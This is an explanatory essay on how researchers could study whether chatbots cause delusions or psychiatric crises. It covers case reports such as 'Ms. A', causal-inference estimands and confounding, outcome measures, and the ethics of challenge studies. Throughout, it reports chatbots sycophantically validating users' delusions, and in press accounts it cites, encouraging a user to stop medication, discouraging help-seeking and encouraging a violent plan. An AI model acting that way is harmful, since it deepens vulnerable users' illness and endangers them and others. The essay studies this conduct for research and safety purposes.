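# Studying chatbot-induced delusion and crisis without experimentally inducing it

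## What has been reported and what it would take to show a cause

Since 2025, journalists and psychiatrists have described people who developed or deepened delusions during long conversations with AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and others who fell into a suicidal or psychiatric crisis. In many of these accounts, the chatbot kept agreeing with the person, but nobody has established whether the agreement made them worse. A direct test would be to give some people an agreeable chatbot and others a more skeptical one, then compare how many in each group become ill. But researchers cannot ordinarily expose people on purpose to something they suspect of causing psychosis, so they have to rely on medical records, chat logs, chance differences in when people were exposed, and trials that remove the suspected cause.

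A *chatbot-associated delusion* is a delusion that began or worsened during chatbot use. The term carries no claim about cause.

### Delusion, psychosis and crisis

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence." Its glossary adds that the belief is false and that other members of the person's culture do not ordinarily share it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes both passages and gives the objections that a delusion could happen to be true, that some delusions cannot be disproved in practice, and that exempting shared beliefs rules out group delusions by definition.

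The harder problem for chatbot research is distinguishing a delusion from a strongly held idea, which is sometimes difficult, according to the manual. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who turned to ChatGPT for his son's assignment and, over a three-week spiral, became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. His idea became a delusion at some point in those weeks, and a researcher would have to date that point to tell whether the chatbot's encouragement came before or after it.

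Psychosis is a broader term than delusion. *Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes it as a collection of symptoms that involve some loss of contact with reality, including delusions, hallucinations such as hearing voices, and incoherent speech. Accounts of chatbot cases mention delusions far more often than hallucinations. According to the guide, between 15 and 100 people per 100,000 develop psychosis each year, often between their late teens and mid-20s. Beforehand, people tend to sleep less, withdraw from others and take up unusually intense ideas, and many have psychotic symptoms for more than a year before they are treated. So the illness may be well under way before the date on the hospital record, and possibly before the person's first long chat with a chatbot.

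SAMHSA, the US agency for mental health and substance use services, defines "crisis" loosely in its *Model Definitions for Behavioral Health Emergency, Crisis, and Crisis-Related Services* (2025). The term covers symptoms, situations or events that may soon impair a person's ability to function at home, work, school or in the community. That definition suits a hotline, but a study needs an event with a date, such as a psychiatric admission, a suicide attempt or an emergency visit for mental illness. Delusion and crisis are also separate outcomes, since a person can attempt suicide without any delusion, or hold a delusion for months without an emergency.

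### Why constant agreement looks dangerous

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and praise users whether or not they are right. It comes largely from training, because companies adjust models toward replies that people rate highly, and people like agreement. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research in which popular models validated users 50% more than humans did, including in potentially harmful scenarios.

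The suspected mechanism is a loop, which Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, describes in his editorial on mania, *Chatbots and delusions* (2025). A person prone to psychosis offers a slightly unusual or false thought, the chatbot supports it, and the person returns with a bolder version, which the chatbot also supports. Each reply can feel to the user like confirmation from someone else, although the model builds it largely from the user's own framing. By contrast, the commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* describes psychological treatment as a balance of support and gentle confrontation, and calls it clinically inappropriate to collude with a delusion.

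For mania, Østergaard suspects a somewhat different route, in which the chatbot reinforces the elated mood, keeps pace with racing thoughts, fuels hypersexuality and keeps the person from sleeping. To try this out, he opened a new ChatGPT account and pretended to be at least hypomanic (a milder form of mania). The chatbot helped him pitch a cryptocurrency whose value would follow the planets. He grants that this was a single conversation and that he may have led the chatbot on. A more basic limit is that no patient was involved. Tests of this sort show how models reply to someone who sounds ill, but not how the replies affect people. Much of the early literature had the same gap. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* included seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested models on simulated users.

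### From a hypothesis to reported cases

Østergaard first raised the concern in August 2023, in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. He argued that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, could set off psychosis in predisposed people, especially when the machine confirms far-fetched ideas (Dolan, 2025, *ChatGPT psychosis?*). He gave imaginary examples of a user who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot and another who has devised a plan with it to save the planet. No cases had been verified at the time, and Østergaard later called the concern speculation.

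The press reports came in 2025. The New York Times described a Manhattan accountant who spent up to 16 hours a day with ChatGPT after asking it about simulation theory. He said it told him he was a soul planted in a false world to wake others, and encouraged him to stop taking his medication. Rolling Stone interviewed people whose partners had come to regard the chatbot as a divine mentor. A few of the reported cases ended in death, and in August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide. Monthly views of the 2023 editorial rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June that year, around the time of complaints that an update had made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model too flattering.

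*Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (Østergaard, 2025) proposed that clinicians write up cases with their patients' consent, because journalists cannot examine patients. It also proposed interviewing people who have been through such episodes, mainly to generate hypotheses about mechanism, and running experiments to measure how volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity change as they talk with chatbots, including chatbots set to agree more or less. Østergaard's group has since screened the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients (Aarhus University, *New research*). In the university's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he said he was quite certain that the relationship is causal, but that "my personal opinion is quite uninteresting" until someone tests it.

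### One case in detail

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first case reports from clinical practice. It describes "Ms. A," a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, generalized anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate, and had no previous psychotic or manic episodes. She understood how language models function and had worked with them, though never with chatbots.

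After a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-4o, partly for mundane queries. She also asked about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She suspected that he had made a digital copy of himself and that she was "supposed to find" it. During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy." Its replies warned that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But they also included a long list of traces he had left online and the claim that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life." As her conviction grew, the chatbot gave her the reassurance that became the report's title.

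Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganized, believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors started antipsychotics, tapered the venlafaxine and withheld the methylphenidate. Her delusions resolved and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She also returned to ChatGPT, which had moved to GPT-5 and which she found "much harder to manipulate." Three months later, after losing sleep to air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three more days in hospital.

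| | Before the first admission | Treatment and recovery | Before the second admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Severe loss | Medication for sleep as needed | Loss during air travel |
| Methylphenidate | Taking it | Withheld | Taking it again |
| Venlafaxine | Taking it | Tapered | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Cariprazine | Stopped |
| Chatbot | Immersive use, with validation | No use described | Extensive use, little encouragement of the delusions |

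When doctors suspect a drug of causing a symptom, they check whether the symptom appears with the drug, fades when the patient stops taking it and returns when the patient resumes. Ms. A's symptoms followed that pattern with the chatbot, but also with methylphenidate, venlafaxine and lost sleep. They followed the reverse pattern with the antipsychotic, fading when she took it and returning after she stopped. NIMH lists sleep deprivation and certain prescription medications among the possible causes of psychosis. Because all the factors in the table changed at about the same time, the sequence of events cannot identify any one of them as the cause.

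Pierre and colleagues see evidence pointing both ways. The second episode arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which they take as support for a role "more coincidental than causal." But they believe, based on the logs from before the first admission, that the chatbot did help the delusions form. The validation in those logs came before the admission and matches the content of the delusion. We can't tell from the logs how convinced the patient would have been by morning without those replies, and she had come to the chatbot already looking for a brother she was "supposed to find."

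Karthik Sarma, who co-wrote the report, described three possible links between heavy chatbot use and psychosis for the University of California, San Francisco, where the team works. Chatbot use might be a symptom, much as one of his patients takes many showers when becoming manic, though the showers don't cause the mania. It might also trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or it could make people who were going to become ill anyway do so sooner or more severely. Ms. A's history is compatible with each of these explanations.

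Further case reports have the same problem. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a case with a rival cause, substance use. A patient with no drugs, no lost sleep and no psychiatric history would make a stronger case, but not a conclusive one, because some people with no known risk factor develop psychosis every year. Dolan reports that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch. At NIMH's rates, a population of that size would have between 15,000 and 100,000 new cases of psychosis a year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of those people would have used ChatGPT shortly before they became ill.

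### The counterfactual question

The claim that the chatbot caused Ms. A's first episode means that she would have stayed well without it on the same night, with the same pills and the same lack of sleep. Epidemiologists call this hypothetical night the counterfactual. "Without it" could mean with a chatbot that firmly contradicted her or with no chatbot at all, and whether she would have stayed well could differ between the two. With no chatbot, she might have typed her questions into a search engine, as people in a first psychotic episode often do.

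In the usual notation, *Y*(1) is a person's outcome with the agreeable chatbot and *Y*(0) is the same person's outcome under the alternative. Each outcome is 1 if the person has an episode and 0 if not. The effect on that person is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), which nobody can compute because each person experiences only one of the two conditions.

Researchers can estimate the average effect across many people if the group with the agreeable chatbot and the group without it would have fared alike under the same conditions. Random assignment makes the groups comparable because it does not depend on sleep, medication, family history or any other factor, measured or not, so in large groups these factors balance out except for chance. Each group's rate of episodes can then stand in for what would have happened to the other group under that condition. The difference between the two rates estimates the average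 of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), but it does not show what caused Ms. A's own illness.

Outside a trial, people choose how they use chatbots, and their reasons may be connected with their health. A confounder is a factor that influences both the exposure and the outcome, and it can produce an association between them even when the exposure has no effect. In an invented example, 10,000 of 100,000 people sleep badly. Within a year, 1 in 100 of the bad sleepers has a psychotic episode, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the others, and chatbots don't affect the risk in either group. Half of the bad sleepers use a chatbot heavily because they are awake at night, and a tenth of the others also use one heavily. The 14,000 heavy users then have 59 episodes, or 4.2 per 1,000, while the remaining 86,000 people have 131, or 1.5 per 1,000. Heavy users have almost three times the risk even though chatbots have no effect.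 If heavy use had been assigned at random, both groups would have had about 1.9 episodes per 1,000.

Age and prior vulnerability are both confounders. Psychotic symptoms often first emerge in adolescence and early adulthood, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes that generative AI use is also highest in those years. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed young adults and found that those at risk for psychosis used chatbots differently from their peers and were much more likely to report delusion-like experiences. The survey measured everything at one time, so it cannot show which came first, and Buck and Maheux make no causal claim.

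If researchers have measured a confounder, they can adjust for it by comparing similar people, such as bad sleepers with other bad sleepers. But sleep loss can also be a result of chatbot use. Ms. A lost her first night of sleep to hospital duty, before she had opened ChatGPT, so that loss is a confounder. She spent the next sleepless night talking to the chatbot. If the conversation kept her awake and the lack of sleep triggered her psychosis, then the chatbot caused harm partly through sleep loss, and a study that adjusted for sleep would remove some of the effect it was trying to measure.

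### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Press and academic writers often call all of this "AI psychosis" or "AI-induced psychosis." Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object to both names, the first because it covers too much. One published definition includes any psychiatric symptom that begins or worsens after intense or prolonged AI use, so an anxious person whose insomnia got worse would qualify. Delusions about a new machine also do not amount to a new disease. An 1810 record of the patient James Tilly Matthews describes a mechanical "air loom" that he believed was influencing him.

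They object to "induced" because of what it implies about cause. Psychiatric illness rarely has a single cause, and even psychosis that follows drug use seems to require some predisposition as well as the drug. They compare "AI-induced psychosis" to "job loss psychosis." They also argue that if chatbots could produce psychosis in healthy people, clinics might be expected to see many more cases by now. That argument carries weight against a large effect but very little against a moderate one, because the top of NIMH's range for the yearly incidence of psychosis is nearly seven times the bottom, and a 20% rise among heavy chatbot users would be too small to notice within that range.

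Nielsen and Osler think the provocative name "AI psychosis" is useful because it keeps public pressure on the companies. In *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, Hudon and Stip (2025) use it strictly as a descriptive label and make no causal claim. The San Francisco group prefers "AI-associated psychosis" because, as Sarma says, they do not know what the relationship is.

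The point about multiple causes is correct, but it is a much stronger objection to the word "induced" than to the research. A study can estimate the effect of a cause that is neither the only one nor sufficient by itself. Suppose that among people with a history of mood disorder, an agreeable chatbot raises the yearly risk of a psychotic episode from 10 in 1,000 to 15. All 15 people will have other causes in their history, but five of the episodes would not have happened that year without the chatbot. Causes can also work only in combination. If Ms. A's first episode required both the lost sleep and the chatbot's validation, then either a night's rest or a chatbot that withheld validation would have prevented it. Correctly identifying lost sleep as a cause would therefore not rule out the chatbot as another.

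## Which effect a study should estimate

Whether chatbots worsen people's mental states depends on the alternative. Suppose that, of 1,000 people with a history of psychosis, 50 would relapse within six months if none used a chatbot, 40 if all used one that questions implausible beliefs, and 60 if all used one that validates those beliefs. If half of users have each kind, users relapse as often as nonusers, and a study of "chatbot use" would correctly find an average effect of zero. Yet switching the validating chatbot's users to the questioning one would prevent a third of their relapses.

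A study has to state its *estimand*, the exact quantity it tries to estimate. The estimand specifies whose outcome is measured, under which exposure, compared with what, and over what time. The exposure alone can be defined in several ways. A parent deciding whether to allow a chatbot needs the effect of any use, compared with whatever the child would do instead. Someone who wants to set a time limit needs the effect of heavy use compared with light use. This is harder to define because heavy use includes both five hours of debugging code and five hours of talking to a chatbot as if it were a dead brother. A company deciding whether to withdraw a model needs the effect of that version compared with its replacement. A designer might need the effect of one behavior, such as validating a delusion, and a court might need the effect of a single message.

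### Causal effects of a conversation

*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) separates these questions formally. Its running example is an experiment that randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. A therapist and an internet troll both get the uncivil one. The therapist calms the exchange down and the troll answers with an insult, so their conversations differ greatly even though they received the same treatment.

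| What differs | The comparison | Can researchers set it independently of the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational condition | Assignment to one chatbot setup or another, whatever follows | Yes |
| Opening message | One first message from the chatbot or another | Yes, if the chatbot speaks first |
| Policy | One rule for producing replies or another | Yes, if the rule stays fixed |
| Individual message | One reply or another after the same history | Only at turns where they randomize the reply |
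| Realized conversation | One transcript or another, or more or less of some feature, such as validation | No |

The policy, written π, is the rule that turns the conversation so far into the next reply, or into probabilities over possible replies. It includes the trained model, the instructions the company gives it and settings such as how random the wording is. A study condition can combine a policy with an opening message or a persona. On most commercial chatbots the user writes first, so even the chatbot's first message depends on what the user wrote.

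The conversation that actually takes place depends partly on the user. Suppose two people use the same validating model. One asks for recipes, while the other, who is in the early stages of a psychotic illness, asks whether his neighbors are sending him coded signals. Only the second will have a delusion validated. If he later has a psychotic episode, his transcript will contain more validation than the first user's even if the validation had no effect, because his illness led to both the questions and the episode. In Fresh and Shin's general account, a person's traits affect the outcome directly and also shape their messages, which shape the conversation history and, through it, the next reply. The user's phrasing can also affect the reply. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers simulated tests in which models were more likely to reinforce a delusion when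 the user only hinted at it.

Psychiatrists faced this problem decades ago when they studied stressful life events. *Life event stress and psychiatric illness* describes research in which people with schizophrenia reported an excess of upsetting events, including family, housing and legal trouble. The excess disappeared once the researchers left out events that the patients' own behavior might have influenced. The same rule would exclude almost everything in a chatbot transcript, because the user's messages influence the chatbot's replies.

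The harm done by a single reply is also hard to estimate, because the comparison requires people with the same history who received different replies, and long conversations are practically unique. Some replies also never occur after some histories. A model that has agreed with a user for two hundred messages may never contradict him at message 201, so the data contain no similar user who was contradicted. The same words can also mean different things depending on what came before. Fresh and Shin give the example of a chatbot telling someone that it understands their concern, which can seem sincere after a respectful exchange and patronizing after a dismissive one. They suggest randomizing the reply at chosen turns. That gives a valid comparison, but only for the kinds of moments at which the researchers intervened.

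The effect of the policy is the best target for most chatbot research, because researchers or companies can change the policy without the user's help, and because the policy is what a company decides. But a difference in relapses between two policies would not show that validation was responsible, since a validating model may also write longer and warmer replies and keep people up later. Researchers could try to isolate the effect of validation by treating the assigned policy as an *instrument*, something that shifts how much validation people receive. This requires the policy to affect relapse only through validation, which is implausible if it also affects sleep.

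### One question written out

For a policy *a* and a policy *b*, the average effect is E[*Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*b*)], where *Y*(*a*) is a person's outcome if policy *a* governs the chatbot's replies and E is the average over a stated population. A concrete version, with details chosen for illustration, might be:

- The population is adults whom a clinic has treated for a psychotic disorder in the past five years, who are now stable, and who already use a chatbot at least weekly.
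- Policy *a* is a fixed model with instructions to affirm the user's interpretation of events.
- Policy *b* is the same model with instructions to acknowledge distress, decline to endorse implausible beliefs and offer other explanations.
- *Y* is 1 if the person has a psychotic relapse, as judged by a clinician who doesn't know which policy the person had, within 180 days of first getting access, and 0 otherwise.

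The estimand is E[*Y*₁₈₀(*a*) − *Y*₁₈₀(*b*)]. A value of 0.02 would mean that 20 more people per 1,000 relapse within 180 days with the validating model (policy *a*) than with the reality-testing model (policy *b*). The average includes everyone in the population, even people who try the chatbot once and people who abandon policy *b* because it annoys them. If users leave the reality-testing model for a more flattering competitor, the estimand includes the resulting loss of benefit.

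Writing the question down is useful even if nobody can run the trial, because a study based on medical records can then try to estimate the same effect, and readers can see where it falls short. Keeping the policy fixed is hard outside a trial because companies update their models and some chatbots carry memories from one conversation to the next. Recording Ms. A's exposure as "ChatGPT use" would make it look the same before both of her admissions, although the model had changed in between.

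Small changes to the list change the question. If the population is teenagers who have never been ill, the estimand concerns new illness. If policy *b* is no chatbot at all, the estimand is the effect of using a chatbot, which can have the opposite sign from the original effect.

### New illness, worsening, and AI as the subject of a delusion

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous proposed a typology in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 that sorts cases by the chatbot's role. Torous, a psychiatrist who treats psychosis, explained it in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026). The chatbot is a *catalyst* when it triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness. It is an *amplifier* when it worsens existing symptoms, as when a patient who was managing well stays up all night in a fake romance and starts withdrawing from people. It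 is a *coauthor* when it helps develop a story that leads to risky acts. Torous's example is a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot had encouraged his plan. The chatbot is an *object* when the delusion is about the chatbot itself.

Chatbots are bound to increase the number of delusions about chatbots, whether or not they make more people ill. Nielsen and Osler quote the psychologist Paul Meehl's remark that nobody can have a delusion about Jesuits without having learned of them. A person developing schizophrenia may come to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers, but Torous thinks such a person would probably develop schizophrenia without the chatbot. If a man who would have believed that his television was speaking to him now believes it of ChatGPT, the number of AI delusions rises by one and the number of ill people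 stays the same. A study that counted delusions mentioning AI would find a large effect of no medical importance. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* also distinguishes beliefs that a recommendation algorithm is spying on the user from delusions that grow through dialogue with a chatbot.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, applied the typology to patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They set aside 28 patients whose delusions featured AI but whose notes documented no chatbot use. They then classified another 28 whose notes described chatbot use that worsened psychosis. Eighteen were amplifier cases, six were object, three were catalyst and none were coauthor, while one fit none of the four types. Two raters agreed on 83.3%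 of the classifications, and a third settled the rest.

Seventeen of those 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, yet only three counted as catalyst cases. Ten patients were outside the amplifier group, so at least seven of the first-episode patients were amplifier cases. A first episode is therefore not always a catalyst case, because a chatbot can worsen early symptoms before anyone diagnoses an episode. Definitions of "catalyst" also differ, since Bergson and colleagues reserve it for previously healthy people, whereas Torous requires only that the person has no history of psychotic illness. Ms. A had earlier depression and anxiety, so her first episode could qualify under his definition but not theirs.

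"Catalyst" and "amplifier" are causal conclusions. A rater who codes a case as "catalyst" has decided that the chatbot triggered the illness, which a single patient's notes cannot establish. The typology is more useful for planning studies than for coding their results. Studies should treat people with no history of psychosis and people with an established illness as separate populations, each with its own estimand. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, suspect that the mechanisms also differ, and that new delusions in healthy people may have more in common with conspiracy belief or cult recruitment than with schizophrenia.

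### What each outcome measure misses

Diagnoses are the easiest outcome to find in records, but they suit first episodes better than worsening, since a patient with schizophrenia who gets much worse keeps the same diagnosis. They also miss everyone who never sees a doctor. No diagnosis corresponds to a chatbot-associated delusion, and the 28 Vanderbilt patients were spread over seven categories, the largest of which was "unspecified psychosis" with eight patients.

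Psychiatric admissions have exact dates and capture severe worsening, but they depend on whether a bed is free and miss people whose families cope at home. A reality-testing model could also have more admissions than a validating one, despite being safer, if it leads ill people to go to hospital and the validating model keeps them away. Press accounts that Augustin and colleagues cite describe chatbots discouraging users from seeking help.

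Symptom scales can detect changes too mild to lead to hospital treatment, and researchers can choose when to use them. But someone who is certain of a belief has no reason to report it as a symptom, so a questionnaire may miss people a trained interviewer would identify. A higher score among chatbot users could also partly reflect low mood, because psychotic experiences in the general population often occur together with depression. For this reason, Kounali, Zammit and colleagues (2014), in *Common versus psychopathology-specific risk factors for psychotic experiences and depression during adolescence*, modeled the two outcomes jointly in 7,030 members of a birth cohort. Nielsen and Osler suspect that many of the reported cases are acute psychoses that pass within weeks or even days, and a survey every six months could miss those.

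Chat logs record delusional language minute by minute, including from people who never see a doctor, but this is also the measure furthest from illness. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users, which Augustin and colleagues cite, refers to "possible signs" of psychosis or mania in conversations, not to diagnoses. A novelist, a religious believer and a psychotic patient can type similar sentences, and Nielsen and Osler point out that psychiatrists have trouble making these distinctions even in person. Comparing two policies adds another problem, because the policy affects what people write. A validating model could double the amount of delusional text by prompting users to elaborate, without making anyone more convinced. A model that pushes back might reduce the amount only because users stop mentioning their beliefs.

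Clinician interviews at short intervals are the best main outcome measure for comparing validating chatbot replies with reality-testing ones, with hospital admissions as a check on severity. Chat logs are better for dating when a belief first appeared than for deciding whether someone was ill.

### An episode that would have come anyway

A hypothetical 22-year-old man has slept badly and grown suspicious of his friends over several months. He would have a first psychotic episode in September without a chatbot, but he talks to one through the night about his suspicions and the episode comes in June instead.

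The chatbot is a cause of the June episode under the definition in Rothman and Greenland's *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (2005), which covers anything without which the disease would not have occurred at all, or not until later. But a study could miss this effect if its cutoff date is too late. If *Y* records whether he has had an episode by the end of July, it is 1 with the chatbot and 0 without. If the cutoff is the end of December, *Y* is 1 either way, and the effect on him is zero.

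Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, showed how much this can conceal. In their example, 24 people exposed to radiation develop leukemia within 20 years, and 18 of them would have done so by then without the exposure. The radiation may have caused six cases and not affected the other 18. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, harming all 24 people. A perfect comparison group would show six excess cases either way. Determining how many of the other 18 the radiation affected requires assumptions about the biology. A court asking whether a chatbot contributed to one plaintiff's psychosis would have the same problem, even with results from an ideal trial.

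Researchers can learn more by recording when episodes happen as well as how many there are. Let *T* be the number of days until a person's first episode. The average change in episode-free days over a year is E[min(*T*(*a*), 365) − min(*T*(*b*), 365)]. Suppose 40 people in 1,000 would have an episode after day 100 of the year under policy *b*, and policy *a* brings each of these forward by 90 days and causes no others. The one-year risk is 4% under both policies, but under policy *a* the group loses 3,600 episode-free days, or 3.6 per person. If policy *a* instead caused ten more people to have an episode, all on day 5, the group would lose the same number of days, but the one-year risk would rise by one percentage point. A study needs both the risk and the change in episode-free days to distinguish these cases, and a mixture of the two would still be hard to separate.

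Earlier discovery of the illness can also look like faster onset. Someone who reads the man's chats in June may take him to a doctor three months sooner than otherwise, even though his psychosis began on the same day it would have without the chats. He would be admitted earlier and might be better off. A study can distinguish this from harm only if its outcome dates the symptoms separately from the treatment.

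How likely acceleration is may depend on the illness. In *Life events and psychiatric disorders Part 2*, Brown, Harris and Peto (1973) developed a method to tell whether stressful events trigger an illness that would probably have come before long anyway, or have a "formative" effect, bringing it on much earlier or causing it altogether. They found a triggering effect in schizophrenia and a formative one in depression. If chatbots act on schizophrenia as those events did, the difference between two policies would be largest in the first weeks or months and could shrink to almost nothing by the end of a year.

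## When ethics boards allow research that may cause psychological harm

A randomized trial could directly estimate how many relapses a validating chatbot causes, by assigning adults with a history of psychosis to either the validating or the reality-testing model for 180 days. Researchers would first need permission from a research ethics board, the committee that must approve research on people, which Americans call an institutional review board or IRB. The argument for refusing is:

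1. Constant validation may cause serious harm, such as a psychotic relapse or a suicide attempt.
2. The harm may not be reversible.
3. Participants gain nothing from the validation.
4. The people most at risk may be the least able to consent.
5. Therefore, researchers may not assign people to it.

Psychiatrists debated nearly the same points in the 1990s, when some researchers deliberately provoked psychotic symptoms in patients. In *The schizophrenia ketamine challenge study debate*, Carpenter (1999) framed the question as whether such studies cause acute distress and lasting harm, without direct benefit, in vulnerable people who have not validly consented. Ethics boards had approved some of these studies, so either the boards were wrong or the argument against them has gaps.

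### Objections to the premises

Nobody has shown that validating delusions makes people ill, which is the reason to run the trial. Ethicists require some doubt of this kind, which they call *clinical equipoise*. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *An Overview of the Issues*, the opening chapter of a 1998 report to the US government, defines it as disagreement among the relevant experts, on the available evidence, over which option is safer or more effective. But the psychiatrists cited so far disagree only about whether validating delusions harms patients or makes little difference, and none of them expects it to help. A trial comparing a warm chatbot with a neutral one for lonely adults could meet the requirement more easily, since warmth might help them.

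Ms. A recovered after a week in hospital but later became ill again, so her recovery does not show that the harm is reversible. Careful researchers might be able to end an episode before it did lasting damage, but only if someone noticed the change in time, and early psychosis often goes unrecognized. Stopping the study also could not undo the harm if a participant died by suicide.

Participants might be safer in the trial than outside it, where some would use a flattering chatbot without monitoring. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission saw some truth in a similar argument about psychiatric research in general, but held that access to care cannot be the main justification for enrolling people. Researchers could also offer the monitoring without the validating chatbot. A stronger argument is that adults may accept risks for other people's benefit, as volunteers in many medical studies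 do. The lack of benefit to participants therefore does not rule out a study by itself, but it makes valid consent more important.

A psychiatric diagnosis doesn't make someone unable to consent, and the commission calls the assumption that it does "prejudicial and incorrect." Up to half of patients hospitalized with acute schizophrenia may have substantially impaired decision-making, according to research it cites, but the share is probably lower among outpatients. Most of the stable adults in the 180-day trial could probably give valid consent on the first day. But if the validating chatbot has the effect researchers fear, some will later lose the insight they need to see that they should leave. Telling participants that the chatbot will endorse almost any belief may also lead them to stop taking its endorsements seriously, but they haven't agreed to the risk if they aren't told.

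These replies make a strong case against exposing people with a history of psychosis to six months of validation, but a much weaker one against exposing healthy adults to twenty minutes of it in a laboratory. The argument's conclusion is too broad because it rules out both.

### The rules a board applies

US boards use the criteria in 45 CFR 46.111, part of the federal Common Rule. UC Davis' *Risks and Benefits of Research* quotes the criteria, which require researchers to minimize risk by using sound procedures that do not expose people to it unnecessarily. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to any benefits for participants and the importance of the knowledge the study is likely to produce. The criteria set no fixed limit on risk, and they allow important knowledge to justify some risk even if participants gain nothing. If medical records or a trial that reduces a chatbot's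 validation of users could answer the question, a board has good reason to refuse a trial that increases validation, because it could expose people to unnecessary risk.

Boards weigh only the risks and benefits that may result from the research itself, according to the Social Security Administration's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*. Observing the conversations of someone who already talks to a validating chatbot every night adds little psychiatric risk, but making the chatbot more validating for a study adds some.

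An ethics board's decision also depends heavily on whether a study involves more than *minimal risk*. University of Nevada, Reno's *Research Risks* defines a study as minimal risk if the expected harm is no more likely and no greater than that of daily life or routine physical or psychological examinations. "Daily life" could mean the participants' own lives or those of the general population. University of Washington's *Minimal Risk* uses the general population. Under that policy, having participants spend five hours a night with a delusion-affirming chatbot would not count as minimal risk just because they already do so.

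For riskier studies, researchers can write stopping rules, which state in advance what will end a session or the whole study. *Single-cell Transcriptome Mapping Identifies Common and Cell-type Specific Genes* describes an experiment in which researchers gave volunteers THC, the main psychoactive ingredient in cannabis. They set stopping rules, had a psychiatrist and a nurse present, and kept the sedative lorazepam available.

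Switzerland's Human Research Act covers projects that seek generalizable knowledge about human illness, including mental illness, whatever methods they use, according to the University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025). A Swiss study of whether chatbots cause delusions would therefore come under the act even if participants only typed.

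### Ketamine, THC and medication withdrawal

A *challenge study* provokes symptoms to learn how an illness works. For example, at doses too low to put people to sleep, the anesthetic ketamine briefly produces psychosis-like symptoms in healthy people and revives symptoms in people with schizophrenia.

*Long-Term Outcome of Patients Who Receive Ketamine during Research* (Lahti, Warfel and colleagues, 2001) reviewed the outcomes of 30 such patients on a research ward in Maryland. The University of Maryland's board had approved the studies. Patients received up to four doses, usually over two weeks, without knowing whether each infusion was ketamine or placebo. Twenty minutes after a typical dose, symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations were 30% worse than with placebo. They were back to their starting level at the next rating, 90 minutes after the dose.

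The ward admitted few patients in an early stage of illness. Several staff members explained each study, and patients had to list its main features and risks before they could join. An independent state representative judged whether patients could consent, and an ombudsman monitored the process. But the center didn't create those last two roles until 1998, about six years after the first ketamine sessions.

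Lahti and colleagues then compared 25 of the patients with 25 others who had taken part in different research on the ward. Over an average of eight months, they found no difference in symptoms, psychiatric care or the amount of antipsychotic medication needed. Two patients had reported stronger delusions in the day after a session, but these passed within 48 hours. These results are reassuring about common harms but much less so about rare ones. If ketamine did lasting harm to one patient in 20, there would be a 28% chance that none of the 25 was affected. Lahti and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to rule out negative effects and that its findings apply only to controlled settings.

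*Gone to Pot* describes an experiment in which 22 healthy adults, screened for psychiatric disorders in themselves and their families, developed temporary psychotic symptoms after an injection of THC. *The Impact of THC and CBD in Schizophrenia* covers a similar trial in 13 outpatients who were stable on antipsychotics and had no substance use disorder. At the lower of two doses, psychotic symptoms worsened by at least three points on a standard scale in 80% of them.

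Screening does not always prevent a serious reaction. *Two cases of "cannabis acute psychosis" following the administration of oral cannabis* reports on a study of driving ability in Lausanne, Switzerland. An ethics committee had approved the study. Two of the eight participants, all healthy men who already used cannabis occasionally, developed acute psychosis.

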